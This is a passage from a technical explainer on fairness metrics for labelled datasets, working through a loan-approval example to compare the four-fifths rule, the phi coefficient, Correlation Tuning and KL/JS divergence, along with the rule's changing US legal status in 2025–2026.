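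They also suggest that a company could escape detection by interviewing many applicants from the protected group without hiring them, which lowers β and weakens the guarantee. But this often seems to fail. Suppose the lender attracted 3,600 more applicants from group d and refused them all. β would fall from 0.30 to 0.03, and the threshold would rise to about 0.496. But group a's approval rate would still be 0.50, so the ratio would drop to 0.06 and the BER of the simple guess would fall to 0.265. Bob could predict the group more easily than before, even though the theorem guarantees less. Detection becomes hard only if both groups' selection rates are low.

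### An exact relation

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, removed β from the relation by changing the way the two errors count. The balanced error rate weights both groups' errors equally. Menon and Williamson use a weighted error instead:

E = (1 − c)(1 − p_a) + c·p_d, where c = 1/(1 + τ)

and τ is the ratio that the decision rule has to reach. Their result is that the ratio is at least τ exactly when E is at least 1 − c. The proof takes one line. Subtracting 1 − c from both sides of E ≥ 1 − c leaves c·p_d ≥ (1 − c)p_a, which is the same as p_d/p_a ≥ (1 − c)/c, and (1 − c)/c equals τ.

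For the four-fifths rule τ = 0.8, so c = 5/9 and 1 − c = 4/9. On the loan file

E = (4/9 × 0.50) + (5/9 × 0.30) = 0.389,

which is below 4/9 = 0.444, so the file fails. With 160 approvals in group d, E would be exactly 4/9. The threshold stays the same for every file, whereas Feldman's changes with the selection rate.

Menon and Williamson also show why the balanced error rate needed the correction. This error rate always equals 1/2 minus half the demographic parity difference, which matches the earlier result on guessing a person's group. When the ratio is 0.8, group a's rate is 1.25β, so the difference is β/4, and half of that is the β/8 in Feldman's threshold. The theorem converts a limit on the ratio into a limit on the difference, and the limit on the difference depends on β.

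The exact version is useful for training models, because many training methods can minimise a weighted error. However, the weighted error only determines whether the ratio passes the threshold, not what the ratio is. A developer who wanted a ratio of 0.9 instead of 0.8 would have to change c from 5/9 to 10/19 and start again. For the demographic parity difference, the weight is 1/2 whatever the target.

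### A screening guideline, not the law

Many developers describe the ratio as a legal test, but Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) argue in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that this gets the law wrong. They distinguish three meanings of "disparate impact": a body of discrimination law, a finding by a court or regulator that someone has violated it, and the metric that Feldman and colleagues introduced. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding in court. They say that only regulators with limited resources use the rule, outside court and in employment cases. As recently as August 2026, Barach still called the rule the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact in the United States.

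A plaintiff in court starts with statistical evidence of a disparity and a causal link to a particular practice. This requires choosing a comparison population. For example, a compliance team asking whether women are under-represented among firefighters who serve Brooklyn could compare the firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Courts have rejected some cases because the plaintiffs chose too broad a population. The team then needs a significance test. Courts commonly accept the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test, which occasionally disagree, and give both more weight than the four-fifths rule.

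Even when a disparity is significant, the employer can defend the practice as a business necessity. According to Watkins and colleagues, lending regulators may ask for evidence that a model is the least discriminatory one that still provides enough value to the lender. The two-by-two table contains none of this information. We can't tell from the loan file's ratio of 0.60 whether the two groups' applicants had similar incomes, or whether another approval policy would have worked as well with a smaller gap.

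Watkins and colleagues also object that the metric changed the rule it came from. The Guidelines compare each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. Feldman's definition compares the minority with the majority. If the majority had an approval rate of 0.30 and the minority 0.50, the Guidelines' ratio would be 0.60 and Feldman's would be 1.67, so the file would pass. (Fairlearn's function avoids this by always dividing the lowest rate by the highest.)

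Reducing an attribute to two groups can also hide a gap. Suppose group d in the loan file combines two smaller groups of 200 applicants each, with 84 approvals in one and 36 in the other. The ratios of their approval rates to group a's are 0.84 and 0.36. The combined ratio of 0.60 is accurate for neither and hides that one is above the four-fifths threshold.

The critique applies most strongly to software that reports a pass or a fail at 0.8, and Watkins and colleagues trace how popular fairness toolkits built in the rule. It applies less to Feldman's original paper, which included several of the same caveats but still made the majority group the reference. The critique does not undermine the ratio as a statistic, and the lender still approved group d at 60% of group a's rate. But the analyst can't treat 0.8 as an authoritative cut-off, especially outside hiring. A lender can break the law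 with a ratio of 0.85 or comply with it at 0.75.

### The rule's legal position in 2026

The rule is also losing support among the regulators who wrote it. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible and required agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order can't repeal disparate-impact liability under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, because Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

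The EEOC has followed the new policy. According to *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Seyfarth, the agency's enforcement plan prioritizes disparate treatment and reduces reliance on disparate impact as far as possible. The EEOC has also voted to rescind its guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records.

Two of the ten pending items in the EEOC's *2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) would also cut back the Uniform Guidelines, according to another law firm, Ogletree (2026). One would rescind the interpretive parts, including the four-fifths rule, with a final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The other would end the duty to keep records of selection by race, sex and ethnicity, and must first go through public comment. In October 2026 Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported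 that the agency had sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review. Existing requirements stay in force until a final rule takes effect.

Even then, the four-fifths rule would not disappear from federal regulation at once. A notice from the EEOC (2025) lists four parts of the federal code that contain the Guidelines, three of which belong to other agencies. Ogletree quotes the EEOC as saying that its rescission "would not impact other agencies' interpretation and application" of them. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII. Employers would face these claims without the Guidelines' accepted method for showing that a selection procedure is job-related. Ogletree considers it an open question whether courts will keep treating the Guidelines' principles as persuasive.

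New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit every year for automated tools that employers use in hiring or promotion. As Barach notes, the audit must report selection rates and impact ratios. The city's rules define the impact ratio as a category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. For a tool that gives scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of a category's candidates who score above the median.

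The audits differ from the four-fifths rule in two ways. The city sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 0.60 does not fail for that reason, although the employer has to publish the figure. Auditors also have to report ratios for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, which a single ratio between two groups would not show separately. The figures describe a tool's selections or scores, so they are model metrics rather than dataset metrics.

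## The phi coefficient

The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation between two columns of ones and zeros, one recording the group (1 for group a) and the other recording the label. Unlike the difference and the ratio, which compare only the two approval rates, it also depends on the relative sizes of the groups.

An analyst can compute phi from the four cells of the table. Let n_a1 and n_a0 be the numbers of approved and refused applicants in group a, and n_d1 and n_d0 the same numbers for group d. With n_a, n_d, n_1 and n_0 for the row and column totals, the formula is

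phi = (n_a1 × n_d0 − n_a0 × n_d1) / √(n_a × n_d × n_1 × n_0).

On the loan file this gives

(300 × 280 − 300 × 120) / √(600 × 400 × 420 × 580) = 48,000 / 241,793 = 0.199.

The numerator is the product of the cells on one diagonal of the table minus the product of the other two. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Ekström (2011), in *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate*, credits Karl Pearson (1900), Franz Boas (1909) and George Udny Yule (1912) with proposing phi independently. Pearson preferred the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each yes-or-no column comes from cutting a continuous quantity in two. Yule, his former student, objected that some categories have no such quantity behind them, since people who have died of smallpox "are all equally dead". Phi treats a loan approval as a plain yes-or-no fact, while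 the tetrachoric correlation treats it as a sign that an underlying quantity, such as a credit score, passed some threshold.

### What goes into the number

A correlation is a covariance divided by the two columns' standard deviations. The covariance of group and label is the excess share from the independence calculation, r(1 − r)(p_a − p_d). A column of ones and zeros in which a share s are ones has a standard deviation of √(s(1 − s)). Dividing gives

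phi = r(1 − r)(p_a − p_d) / [√(r(1 − r)) × √(q(1 − q))] = (p_a − p_d) × √(r(1 − r)) / √(q(1 − q)).

For the loan file, this is 0.20 × 0.490/0.494 = 0.199.

The difference in label rates gives phi its sign and makes it zero at parity. The factor √(r(1 − r)) is largest, at 0.5, when the groups are the same size, and shrinks towards zero as either group becomes rare. The factor √(q(1 − q)) varies in the same way with the share of each label, but it is in the denominator, so for a given difference phi grows when nearly everyone has the same label. The two factors cancel when q equals r or 1 − r, which makes phi equal to the demographic parity difference. In the loan file, r is 0.40 and q is 0.42, so phi and the difference are almost the same.

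There is another way to reach the same number. Amazon's "demographic disparity", group d's share of the refusals minus its share of the approvals, is 0.197 on the loan file. The demographic parity difference asks how much the label rate changes with the group, and Amazon's figure asks how much the group mix changes with the label. Phi is the geometric mean of the two:

√(0.200 × 0.197) = 0.199.

Phi is therefore symmetric. It stays the same if the analyst swaps group and label, while the demographic parity difference would change from 0.200 to 0.197.

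### Explained variance and chi-square

The square of phi is the share of the label's variance that group membership explains. The variance of the label column is q(1 − q) = 0.2436. Part of it remains within each group, because the lender approved some applicants and refused others in both:

0.60 × (0.50 × 0.50) + 0.40 × (0.30 × 0.70) = 0.2340.

The other 0.0096 comes from the gap between the groups' rates, and 0.0096/0.2436 = 0.039, which is 0.199². This holds for any table. Group a's rate is r(p_a − p_d) above the base rate and group d's is (1 − r)(p_a − p_d) below it. The between-group variance is the average squared distance,

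(1 − r) × r²(p_a − p_d)² + r × (1 − r)²(p_a − p_d)² = r(1 − r)(p_a − p_d)²,

and dividing by q(1 − q) gives phi squared.

Guessing the base rate of 0.42 for every applicant gives an average squared error of 0.2436. Guessing 0.50 for group a and 0.30 for group d reduces that error by only 3.9%, yet the lender would have to approve 80 more people from group d to match group a's rate. Group membership can matter a good deal to the people in a group even when it does little to predict individual decisions.

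Phi squared also leads to the chi-square test, one of the tests that US courts accept in disparate impact cases. The chi-square statistic compares each cell with the count expected if group and label were independent. For approvals in group a, that count is 600 × 420/1,000 = 252. The actual count is 300, so it is 48 too high, and in a two-by-two table the other three cells must also be off by 48. Each cell contributes its squared deviation divided by its expected count:

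48²/252 + 48²/168 + 48²/348 + 48²/232 = 39.4.

The chi-squared statistic equals n × phi², or 1,000 × 0.0394 = 39.4. If the columns were independent, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so chance is a very poor explanation for the lender's gap.

The identity separates the strength of the association from the number of rows, n, which a significance test combines. Phi measures the strength regardless of n, and for a given phi, n determines how sure an analyst can be that the association is real. A phi of about 0.062 is enough to pass the 5% threshold with 1,000 rows, but with 100,000 rows the required phi falls to about 0.0062.

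### The case for a correlation

Supporters value phi because it summarizes the whole dataset in one signed number on a fixed scale. It measures how strongly group membership is associated with labels across all rows. Vasquez and colleagues include it among their dataset metrics under its machine-learning name, the Matthews correlation coefficient, and call it "particularly useful for imbalanced datasets".

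Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, use the phi coefficient, the correlation between label and group, as their measure of data bias. They study what happens when it differs between the training data and the data the model is later used on. Their main theoretical result is that a higher correlation worsens the best available trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity. In the extreme case, where every member of group a has a positive label and nobody in group d does, a perfectly accurate model has the largest possible gap, and a model at parity must get many labels wrong.

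The result assumes that r and q are fixed. Roh and colleagues prove that phi is then the demographic parity difference times a constant, so the theorem supports using the difference equally well. When they let r and q vary, they have to multiply the correlation by a correction factor. The theory shows that the gap in the labels matters, but not that phi is the best way to compare files with different group shares.

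Cramér's V extends phi to more than two groups or labels. It is the square root of chi-square / (n × m), where m is one less than the number of groups or the number of labels, whichever is smaller. For a two-by-two table m is 1, so V is the absolute value of phi. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) compares V with other measures of association on 20 datasets of facial expressions, where the labels are emotions such as anger and surprise. All the measures ranked the datasets similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.91. The paper recommends V because its scale is easy to read and has established thresholds. For two groups, a value below 0.1 is weak, below 0.3 medium and below 0.5 strong, so the loan file's 0.199 is medium. *Biased Heritage* (2025), a later study of facial expression datasets, also uses V.

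A drawback of the extension is that V has no sign. Phi has one, but it depends on the coding. Ekström proves that the choice of numbers for a column's two values can affect only the sign of phi. In the US census data that Vasquez and colleagues examine, the difference in high-income rates between men and women is +0.077 and phi is −0.159, although both indicate that men have the higher rate.

### When group d is 1% of the file

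Suppose a third lender approves 50% of group a and 30% of group d, as before, but only 10 of its 1,000 applicants are from group d. It approves 495 of 990 applicants from group a and 3 of 10 from group d. The base rate is 0.498, and

phi = 0.20 × √(0.01 × 0.99) / √(0.498 × 0.502) = 0.040.

The difference is still 0.20, the ratio 0.60 and the KL divergence 0.087. Only phi has moved, from 0.199 to a fifth of that.

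There are good reasons to want phi to fall here. Knowing the groups now reduces the squared error of a guess by only 0.16%, so the group column is of little use to a model that learns to be accurate on average. The gap also affects fewer people, and matching group a's rate would take 2 more approvals instead of 80. To reach parity, an otherwise perfect model would have to get 8% of labels wrong on the original file but only 0.2% here. Phi falls less steeply than that error rate, but the difference and the ratio don't fall at all.

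The argument against letting group size affect the score is that an applicant from group d has a 30% chance of approval, compared with 50% for others, however small the group is. Two lenders with the same approval rates for each group can also get different scores because of who lives nearby. A lender could even lower its phi by advertising to group a, without changing either group's approval rate.

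The thresholds make the problem plain. If the third lender refused all 10 applicants from group d and still approved half of group a, phi would be

(495 × 10 − 495 × 0) / √(990 × 10 × 495 × 505) = 0.0995.

Phi can show only a weak association even when a small group receives no positive labels. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues treat unequal group sizes as a separate kind of bias, and write that chi-square detects over- and under-representation independently of group size. This is true at parity, where phi is zero for groups of any size, but phi's other values depend on the group sizes, so anyone who reports phi or Cramér's V should report those sizes too.

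With only ten applicants, the chi-square statistic is 1.6, well below 3.84, so chance could have produced the gap. But a low phi does not by itself mean the evidence is weak. If the third lender had 100,000 applicants in the same proportions, phi would still be 0.040 and chi-square would be 158.

An analyst can remove this effect by weighting the rows so that both groups have the same total weight. With approval rates of 0.50 and 0.30, phi is then 0.204 for all three lenders. But the reason for using phi was to describe the file as a whole, and the weighted figure no longer does that.

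### The largest phi a file allows

Phi equals 1 only if group and label match in every row, meaning that the lender approves everyone in group a and nobody in group d. The number of approvals must then equal the size of group a, so q must equal 1 − r. The first lender had 600 applicants from group a and made 420 approvals, so its phi could not have been 1 even if it had approved nobody in group d.

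The maximum follows from the largest difference that the totals allow, which is the smaller of q/(1 − r) and (1 − q)/r. Multiplying both by √(r(1 − r)) / √(q(1 − q)) gives

phi_max = min(m, 1/m), where m = √[ qr / ((1 − q)(1 − r)) ].

The two expressions are reciprocals, so their minimum is 1 only when m = 1, that is, when q = 1 − r. Ekström gives equivalent bounds and a matching one for negative values. For the loan file, m = √(0.168/0.348) = 0.695, which is the highest phi can be. The lowest is −0.960, because 420 approvals would cover all 400 members of group d and leave only 20 for group a. The range is therefore not symmetric about zero, and a phi of 0.5 in favour of group a would be closer to its limit than a phi of −0.5.

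| Lender | Group d's share | Phi | Largest possible phi | Phi as a share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 0.199 | 0.695 | 0.286 |
| Second | 5% | 0.087 | 0.225 | 0.388 |
| Third | 1% | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.398 |

The last column is the same as Žliobaitė's normalised difference, since phi and its maximum contain the same factor and it cancels.

Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, consider it a serious defect that phi's maximum depends on the totals. They argue that a measure of dependence should reach 1 whenever the dependence is as strong as the totals permit, which phi does not always do. In one of their examples, a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, 2 of 199 vaccinated patients (1%) and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients (12%) died, yet phi is only 0.23. With 21 deaths in all, phi could not have exceeded 0.28, and it could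 have reached 1 only if every unvaccinated patient had died.

They recommend two older statistics instead. Cole's coefficient, which an ecologist introduced in 1949, divides the covariance by the largest value that the totals allow. It is 0.83 for Leicester and 0.048/(0.42 − 0.252) = 0.286 for the loan file. When group a is ahead, it equals Žliobaitė's normalised difference. When the covariance is negative, Cole's coefficient uses a separate limit, so it is −1 if group d gets as many positive labels as the totals allow. The normalised difference went as low as −1.38 in that case.

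Yule's Q replaces the denominator of phi with the sum of the two products in the numerator. It is 0.86 for Leicester and 48,000/120,000 = 0.40 for the loan file. Q depends only on the odds of approval in each group, so it is also 0.40 for the second and third lenders.

Ekström is much less worried because, for given totals, each value of phi corresponds to exactly one value of the tetrachoric correlation. He concludes that choosing between the two is largely a matter of preference. That is fair when testing for an association or comparing files with the same totals, but it gives little help to an analyst who is comparing files with different totals, or who reads Leicester's phi of 0.23 as weak when its tetrachoric correlation is 0.61.

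But the alternatives can overstate dependence. Pohle and colleagues define dependence as perfect whenever any of the four cells is empty. If the first lender had approved only one person out of 1,000, and that person was from group a, Cole's coefficient and Yule's Q would both be 1. Phi would be 0.026, which better describes a file in which nearly everybody got the same answer.

Pohle and colleagues do accept phi as a measure of how close two events are to being the same event. This suits a classifier, whose predicted positives should match the actual positives, so a phi of 1 is a sensible target. A lender is not trying to approve every member of group a and no one else, so a phi of 1 is an odd benchmark for the loan file.

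### Correlation Tuning

Because phi treats the two columns alike, an analyst can bring it to zero by editing either one. Kamiran and Calders's massaging method edits the labels. Xiao, Xue and colleagues edit the group column in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering. Their method, Correlation Tuning, records some advantaged-group members with a favourable label as members of the disadvantaged group and leaves the rest of their rows unchanged.

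The number of rows to change follows from the numerator of phi. Moving k approved applicants from group a to group d leaves n_a1 − k approvals in one group and n_d1 + k in the other. Phi is zero when

(n_a1 − k) × n_d0 − n_a0 × (n_d1 + k) = 0,

which gives

k = (n_a1 × n_d0 − n_a0 × n_d1) / (n_d0 + n_a0).

The numerator is the 48,000 from the calculation of phi, and the denominator is the number of refusals, so k = 48,000/580 = 82.8, or about 83 rows. The method picks these rows at random from the 300 approved applicants in group a.

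| | Approved | Refused | All | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as group a | 217 | 300 | 517 | 0.420 |
| Recorded as group d | 203 | 280 | 483 | 0.420 |
| Both groups | 420 | 580 | 1,000 | 0.420 |

Both rates end up at the base rate because the method doesn't change the total number of approvals. The refusals stay split 300 to 280, and k is the number of rows that gives the approvals the same split.

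The lender still approved the same 420 people and refused the same 580. The 83 applicants relabelled as group d still belong to group a, and they make up 41% of the approvals now recorded for group d. All four metrics show parity on the edited file because they depend only on the counts in the table, so they cannot detect that the group entries are wrong.

Xiao and colleagues edit the group column because this preserves the relations between the label and the other columns, such as income. Changing labels, or adding and deleting rows, would disturb those relations. With two sensitive attributes, such as race and sex, an analyst can repeat the procedure on each column, and correcting one does not undo the correction to the other.

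This also limits the method. If a lender trains its model without the group column, the edited and original files provide the same training data, so they produce the same model. Correlation Tuning can work only through a model that uses the recorded group as an input. Even then, proxy features can preserve a gap. Xiao and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which searches for the number of rows to move that gives the best combined score on two measures of accuracy and three of fairness. It may move more than 83 rows and push phi below zero, so that the recorded link between group d and approvals offsets the proxies. In their experiments, both versions substantially reduced the gaps in trained models' predictions.

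Phi matters less to the method than the description suggests. The formula for k uses only phi's numerator, which is zero exactly when the two approval rates are equal. Setting the difference to zero or the ratio to 1 would therefore give the same 83 rows. Phi's adjustment for group sizes and the base rate, which distinguishes it from the other metrics, has no effect on the answer.

Xiao and colleagues advise practitioners to use the edited data only for training. An auditor checking how the lender treated its applicants has to use the original group column, where the approval rates are still 0.50 and 0.30.

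## KL divergence between the groups' labels

Phi mixes the gap in approval rates with the sizes of the groups. The KL divergence leaves group size out and compares only the two groups' label distributions, which in the loan file are 50% approvals for group a and 30% for group d. For a label with two values, the divergence of group a's distribution, P_a, from group d's, P_d, is

KL(P_a‖P_d) = p_a ln(p_a/p_d) + (1 − p_a) ln[(1 − p_a)/(1 − p_d)].

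### Expected surprise

In information theory, an event with probability p has a surprise of ln(1/p). An event that is certain has zero surprise, and rarer events have more. Suppose two clerks, Ann and Dan, read group a's 600 decisions. Ann expects group a's approval rate and Dan expects group d's. Ann finds approvals and refusals equally surprising. Dan expects few approvals, so an approval surprises him more than it surprises Ann, and a refusal surprises him less.

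| Decision | Share of group a's rows | Dan's surprise | Ann's surprise | Dan's excess | Share × excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.50 | ln(1/0.30) = 1.204 | ln(1/0.50) = 0.693 | +0.511 | +0.255 |
| Refusal | 0.50 | ln(1/0.70) = 0.357 | ln(1/0.50) = 0.693 | −0.336 | −0.168 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | | 0.087 |

The KL divergence is how much more surprised Dan is than Ann on average, and each row of the table is one term of the formula. The refusal term is negative because a refusal surprises Dan less than it surprises Ann. The total can't be negative, because Ann knows the true rates and nobody can be less surprised on average than she is.

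The loan file's divergence is 0.087 nats with natural logarithms, or 0.087/0.693 = 0.126 bits with base-2 logarithms. An ideal code designed for group a's rates needs 600 bits to record that group's 600 decisions. A code designed for group d's rates would need about 75 more, which is 600 × 0.126.

The divergence also measures how quickly a run of decisions reveals which group it came from. An approval multiplies the odds in favour of group a by 0.50/0.30, and a refusal multiplies them by 0.50/0.70. If the decisions come from group a, the logarithm of the odds rises by 0.087 per decision on average. After about 34 decisions, the expected rise reaches ln 20, enough to turn even odds into odds of 20 to 1.

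### The two directions

If Ann and Dan read group d's decisions instead, Ann is the one with the wrong expectations. Her average excess surprise is

KL(P_d‖P_a) = 0.30 ln(0.30/0.50) + 0.70 ln(0.70/0.50) = 0.082 nats.

AWS's *Kullback-Leibler Divergence (KL)* reports a divergence of 0.53 for an example with approval rates of 80% and 30%. Reversing the direction gives 0.58. With binary labels, the divergence is larger when the group in the denominator of the log ratio has the rate closer to 0% or 100%. The two directions agree only if the rates are equal or add up to 100%.

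AWS also warns that the divergence is not a true distance, because it breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. For groups with approval rates of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, the divergence is 0.087 from the first to the second and 0.154 from the second to the third, but 0.511 from the first to the third. An analyst with more than two groups therefore can't add up the divergences between successive groups to get an upper limit on the divergence between the first and last.

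AWS puts the advantaged group first, as does IBM's AIF360 toolkit, whose function accepts either recorded labels or predictions. This order measures how surprising group a's decisions are to someone who expects group d's. An analyst who treats the advantaged group's rate as the benchmark would more naturally want the reverse. The two orders give different numbers, so any published figure needs its direction stated.

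### The case for KL

The formula extends to labels with many values without any change, by adding one term per value. AWS gives the example of a college that rejects, waitlists or accepts its applicants. Suppose the college rejects half of each group. It waitlists 10% of group a and accepts 40%, and it waitlists 30% of group d and accepts 20%. The divergence is

0.50 ln(0.50/0.50) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.30) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.167 nats.

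Merging the last two outcomes into "not rejected" would have hidden the gap. Other measures, including Cramér's V and the total variation distance, can also handle several labels. KL divergence also doesn't account for an acceptance being better than a place on the waiting list. If the waitlist and acceptance figures were swapped in both groups, group d would be ahead on acceptances, 30% to 10%, but the divergence would still be 0.167.

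A second argument for KL divergence is that it has a meaning outside fairness research, as extra surprise, extra storage or weight of evidence. The difference and the ratio are easier to explain to a lender, but neither measures how much a label reveals about which group a person belongs to.

KL also gives more weight to gaps near 0% and 100%. Rates of 0.55 and 0.45 have a divergence of 0.020. Rates of 0.11 and 0.01 also differ by 0.10, but their divergence is 0.169, and rates of 0.99 and 0.89 give 0.081. The disparate impact ratio also shows a large gap at the low end, where it is 0.09, but at the high end it is 0.90, which would look like a minor problem. KL increases at both ends because it doesn't depend on which label the analyst codes as 1. Swapping approvals and refusals only changes the order of the two terms in its sum.

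### Bounds from the difference

The extra weight at the ends comes from the way the divergence builds up. Start with group d's rate equal to group a's and slide it down to its actual value. At each rate t along the way, a small step adds (p_a − t)/[t(1 − t)] times the length of the step, so

KL(P_a‖P_d) = ∫ (p_a − t)/[t(1 − t)] dt, from t = p_d to t = p_a.

The denominator t(1 − t) is largest, at 1/4, when t is 0.5, and shrinks towards zero at both ends. Steps near 0 or 1 therefore add more. Replacing the denominator by its largest value gives a lower bound, a case of Pinsker's inequality:

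KL(P_a‖P_d) ≥ 4 × ∫ (p_a − t) dt = 2(p_a − p_d)².

The upper bound uses ln x ≤ x − 1, the inequality that showed that the divergence is never negative. Applying it to both logarithms gives

KL(P_a‖P_d) ≤ p_a(p_a − p_d)/p_d − (1 − p_a)(p_a − p_d)/(1 − p_d) = (p_a − p_d)² / [p_d(1 − p_d)].

Both bounds are in nats. On the loan file, the lower bound is 2 × 0.04 = 0.080 and the upper bound is 0.04/0.21 = 0.190. The actual divergence, 0.087, is close to the lower bound because both rates are fairly near 0.5. For small gaps, the divergence is about half the upper bound.

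The lower bound implies that the absolute difference is at most √(KL/2), so an analyst can put an upper limit on the gap from a published KL figure alone. For example, a divergence of 0.087 means a gap of at most 0.209, and the actual gap is 0.200.

The divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap, so small values can mislead. Halving the gap in the loan file cuts the divergence by about three-quarters. Approval rates of 0.50 and 0.40 are exactly at the four-fifths threshold for the ratio and the conventional 0.1 threshold for the difference, but their divergence is only 0.020. AWS gives no threshold and says only that values near zero mean similar outcomes, and many readers would probably call 0.020 near zero.

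### KL in Clarify and LiFT

KL reached many practitioners through Clarify, a part of Amazon's SageMaker machine-learning platform that launched in December 2020. Hardt, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe its design in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify*, where they call any metric that needs only the dataset a pre-training bias metric. Their main list contains the imbalance in group sizes, the demographic parity difference, and a version of Amazon's demographic disparity that controls for another column. They put other metrics based on the two label rates, including KL, in an appendix.

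AWS's *Pre-training Bias Metrics* lists eight metrics, six of which depend only on p_a and p_d when the label has two values. On the loan file, the difference, the total variation distance and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic are all 0.20. The KL divergence is 0.087, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure, is 0.021, and the L2 norm, the straight-line distance between the two distributions, is 0.283. All six scores describe the same gap, so six non-zero scores don't mean the file has failed six separate tests.

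Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can still use it but will get no new features. AWS's *Clarify availability change* calls the bias metrics "standardized arithmetic" and advises others to compute them in their own code, which takes one line for KL on a binary label.

Other toolkits use the name "KL divergence" for a different comparison. The LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit (LiFT), open-source software for large datasets (LinkedIn, 2020), includes it as a training-data metric that measures how far a dataset's make-up departs from a reference distribution. The only built-in reference is uniform, with equal shares for every category, but programmers can supply their own.

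Microsoft's version makes the contrast with label gaps plainer. Responsible AI Toolbox's *DistributionBalanceMeasure* compares the shares of the groups with a uniform reference and doesn't use the label column at all. On the loan file, with shares of 0.60 and 0.40, this gives

0.60 ln(0.60/0.50) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.020.

It would stay at 0.020 if the lender approved everyone or refused all of group d. The worked example in Responsible AI Toolbox's *Python Data Balance Analysis* gives a score of 0.058 for sex, which is what a file with 67% of one sex produces, and 1.056 for race. Neither score depends on who received a positive label. A uniform reference is also a poor benchmark for an attribute like race, since few populations divide equally among racial categories.

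### No sign and no ceiling

KL's most serious defect for fairness work is that it has no sign, so it doesn't show which group is ahead. If the lender had approved 280 of group d's 400 applicants instead of 120, group d's rate would be 0.70, which is 20 points ahead, but the divergence would still be 0.087. AWS says that those of its eight metrics with a negative range "can detect negative bias", and KL is not one of them. A report that uses KL therefore also needs the label rates or their difference.

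KL divergence is never negative, so chance gaps in either direction count as positive. In small datasets, this tends to make the estimate too high.

KL also has no upper limit. It is infinite if group d has no positive labels and group a has some, because the first term then divides by zero. The same happens if every label in group d is positive and some in group a are not. QuantEcon's lecture *Statistical Divergence Measures* calls an event that is possible under only one of two distributions a "smoking gun". If the lender never approves anyone from group d, a single approval proves that the applicant came from group a, and this unlimited evidence makes the divergence infinite.

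An infinite divergence is reasonable as a measure of evidence, but it is a poor measure of unfairness. Two lenders that both refuse all of group d get the same infinite score, even if one approves 90% of group a and the other 1%. A single decision can also make the score infinite. The third lender approved half of group a and had only 10 applicants from group d. With one approval among those 10, the divergence is 0.511, and with none it is infinite. Kamishima and colleagues rejected KL for this reason when they needed to measure how far a trained model's distribution differed from that of its training data. They used the Hellinger distance instead, which can't exceed 1.

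In the opposite case, where group a has no positive labels, the first term is 0 × ln 0, which Ben-Gurion University's *Computing KL Divergence* treats as 0 by standard convention. So the direction matters most in these cases. When the lender refuses all of group d and approves half of group a, KL(P_a‖P_d) is infinite and KL(P_d‖P_a) is ln 2 = 0.693.

Software can hide an infinite KL divergence. The R code in *pdf distances*, written for comparing probability curves, adds up only the terms in which both probabilities are above zero. For rates of 0.50 and 0, it would drop the infinite term and return 0.50 ln(0.50/1) = −0.347, although KL divergence is never negative. An analyst who used this function on labels would give the lender that excludes group d entirely a lower score than a lender at parity, which scores 0.

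The value also depends on the base of the logarithm. The loan file's 0.087 nats and 0.126 bits describe the same gap, which isn't apparent if the units are left out. Changing the base multiplies every divergence by the same constant, so it doesn't affect comparisons made in one unit.

### Smoothing and the Jensen-Shannon divergence

The usual way to avoid infinite values is smoothing, which means adding a small number to every cell of the table before computing the rates. Adding 1 to each cell turns 0 approvals out of 10 into 1 out of 12. The other common remedy is the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each group with the average of the two instead of with the other group. AWS's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence (JS)* defines it as

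JS = ½[KL(P_a‖P) + KL(P_d‖P)], where P = ½(P_a + P_d).

On the loan file, the average of the two groups' distributions has an approval rate of 0.40. The groups' KL divergences from that average are 0.0204 and 0.0216, and the JS divergence is their mean, 0.021. JS divergence can't be infinite, because any label that occurs in either group also has a positive probability in the average. It is also the same whichever group comes first.

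| Group d's approvals, out of 10 | KL | KL with 1 added to each cell | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.087 | 0.059 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.223 | 0.144 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 0.511 | 0.294 | 0.102 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.593 | 0.216 |

When a lender excludes group d, the smoothed score depends mostly on the constant the analyst adds. In the last row, adding 0.5 instead of 1 gives 0.876, and adding 0.01 gives 2.76. Smoothing also makes the result depend on the number of rows. If the first lender had refused all 400 of its group d applicants, adding 1 would give 2.31 instead of 0.593. This is defensible, since 400 refusals are stronger evidence of exclusion than 10, but without smoothing, none of the four metrics depends on the number of rows when the proportions are fixed. On the original loan file, adding 1 only changes the divergence from 0.087 to 0.086.

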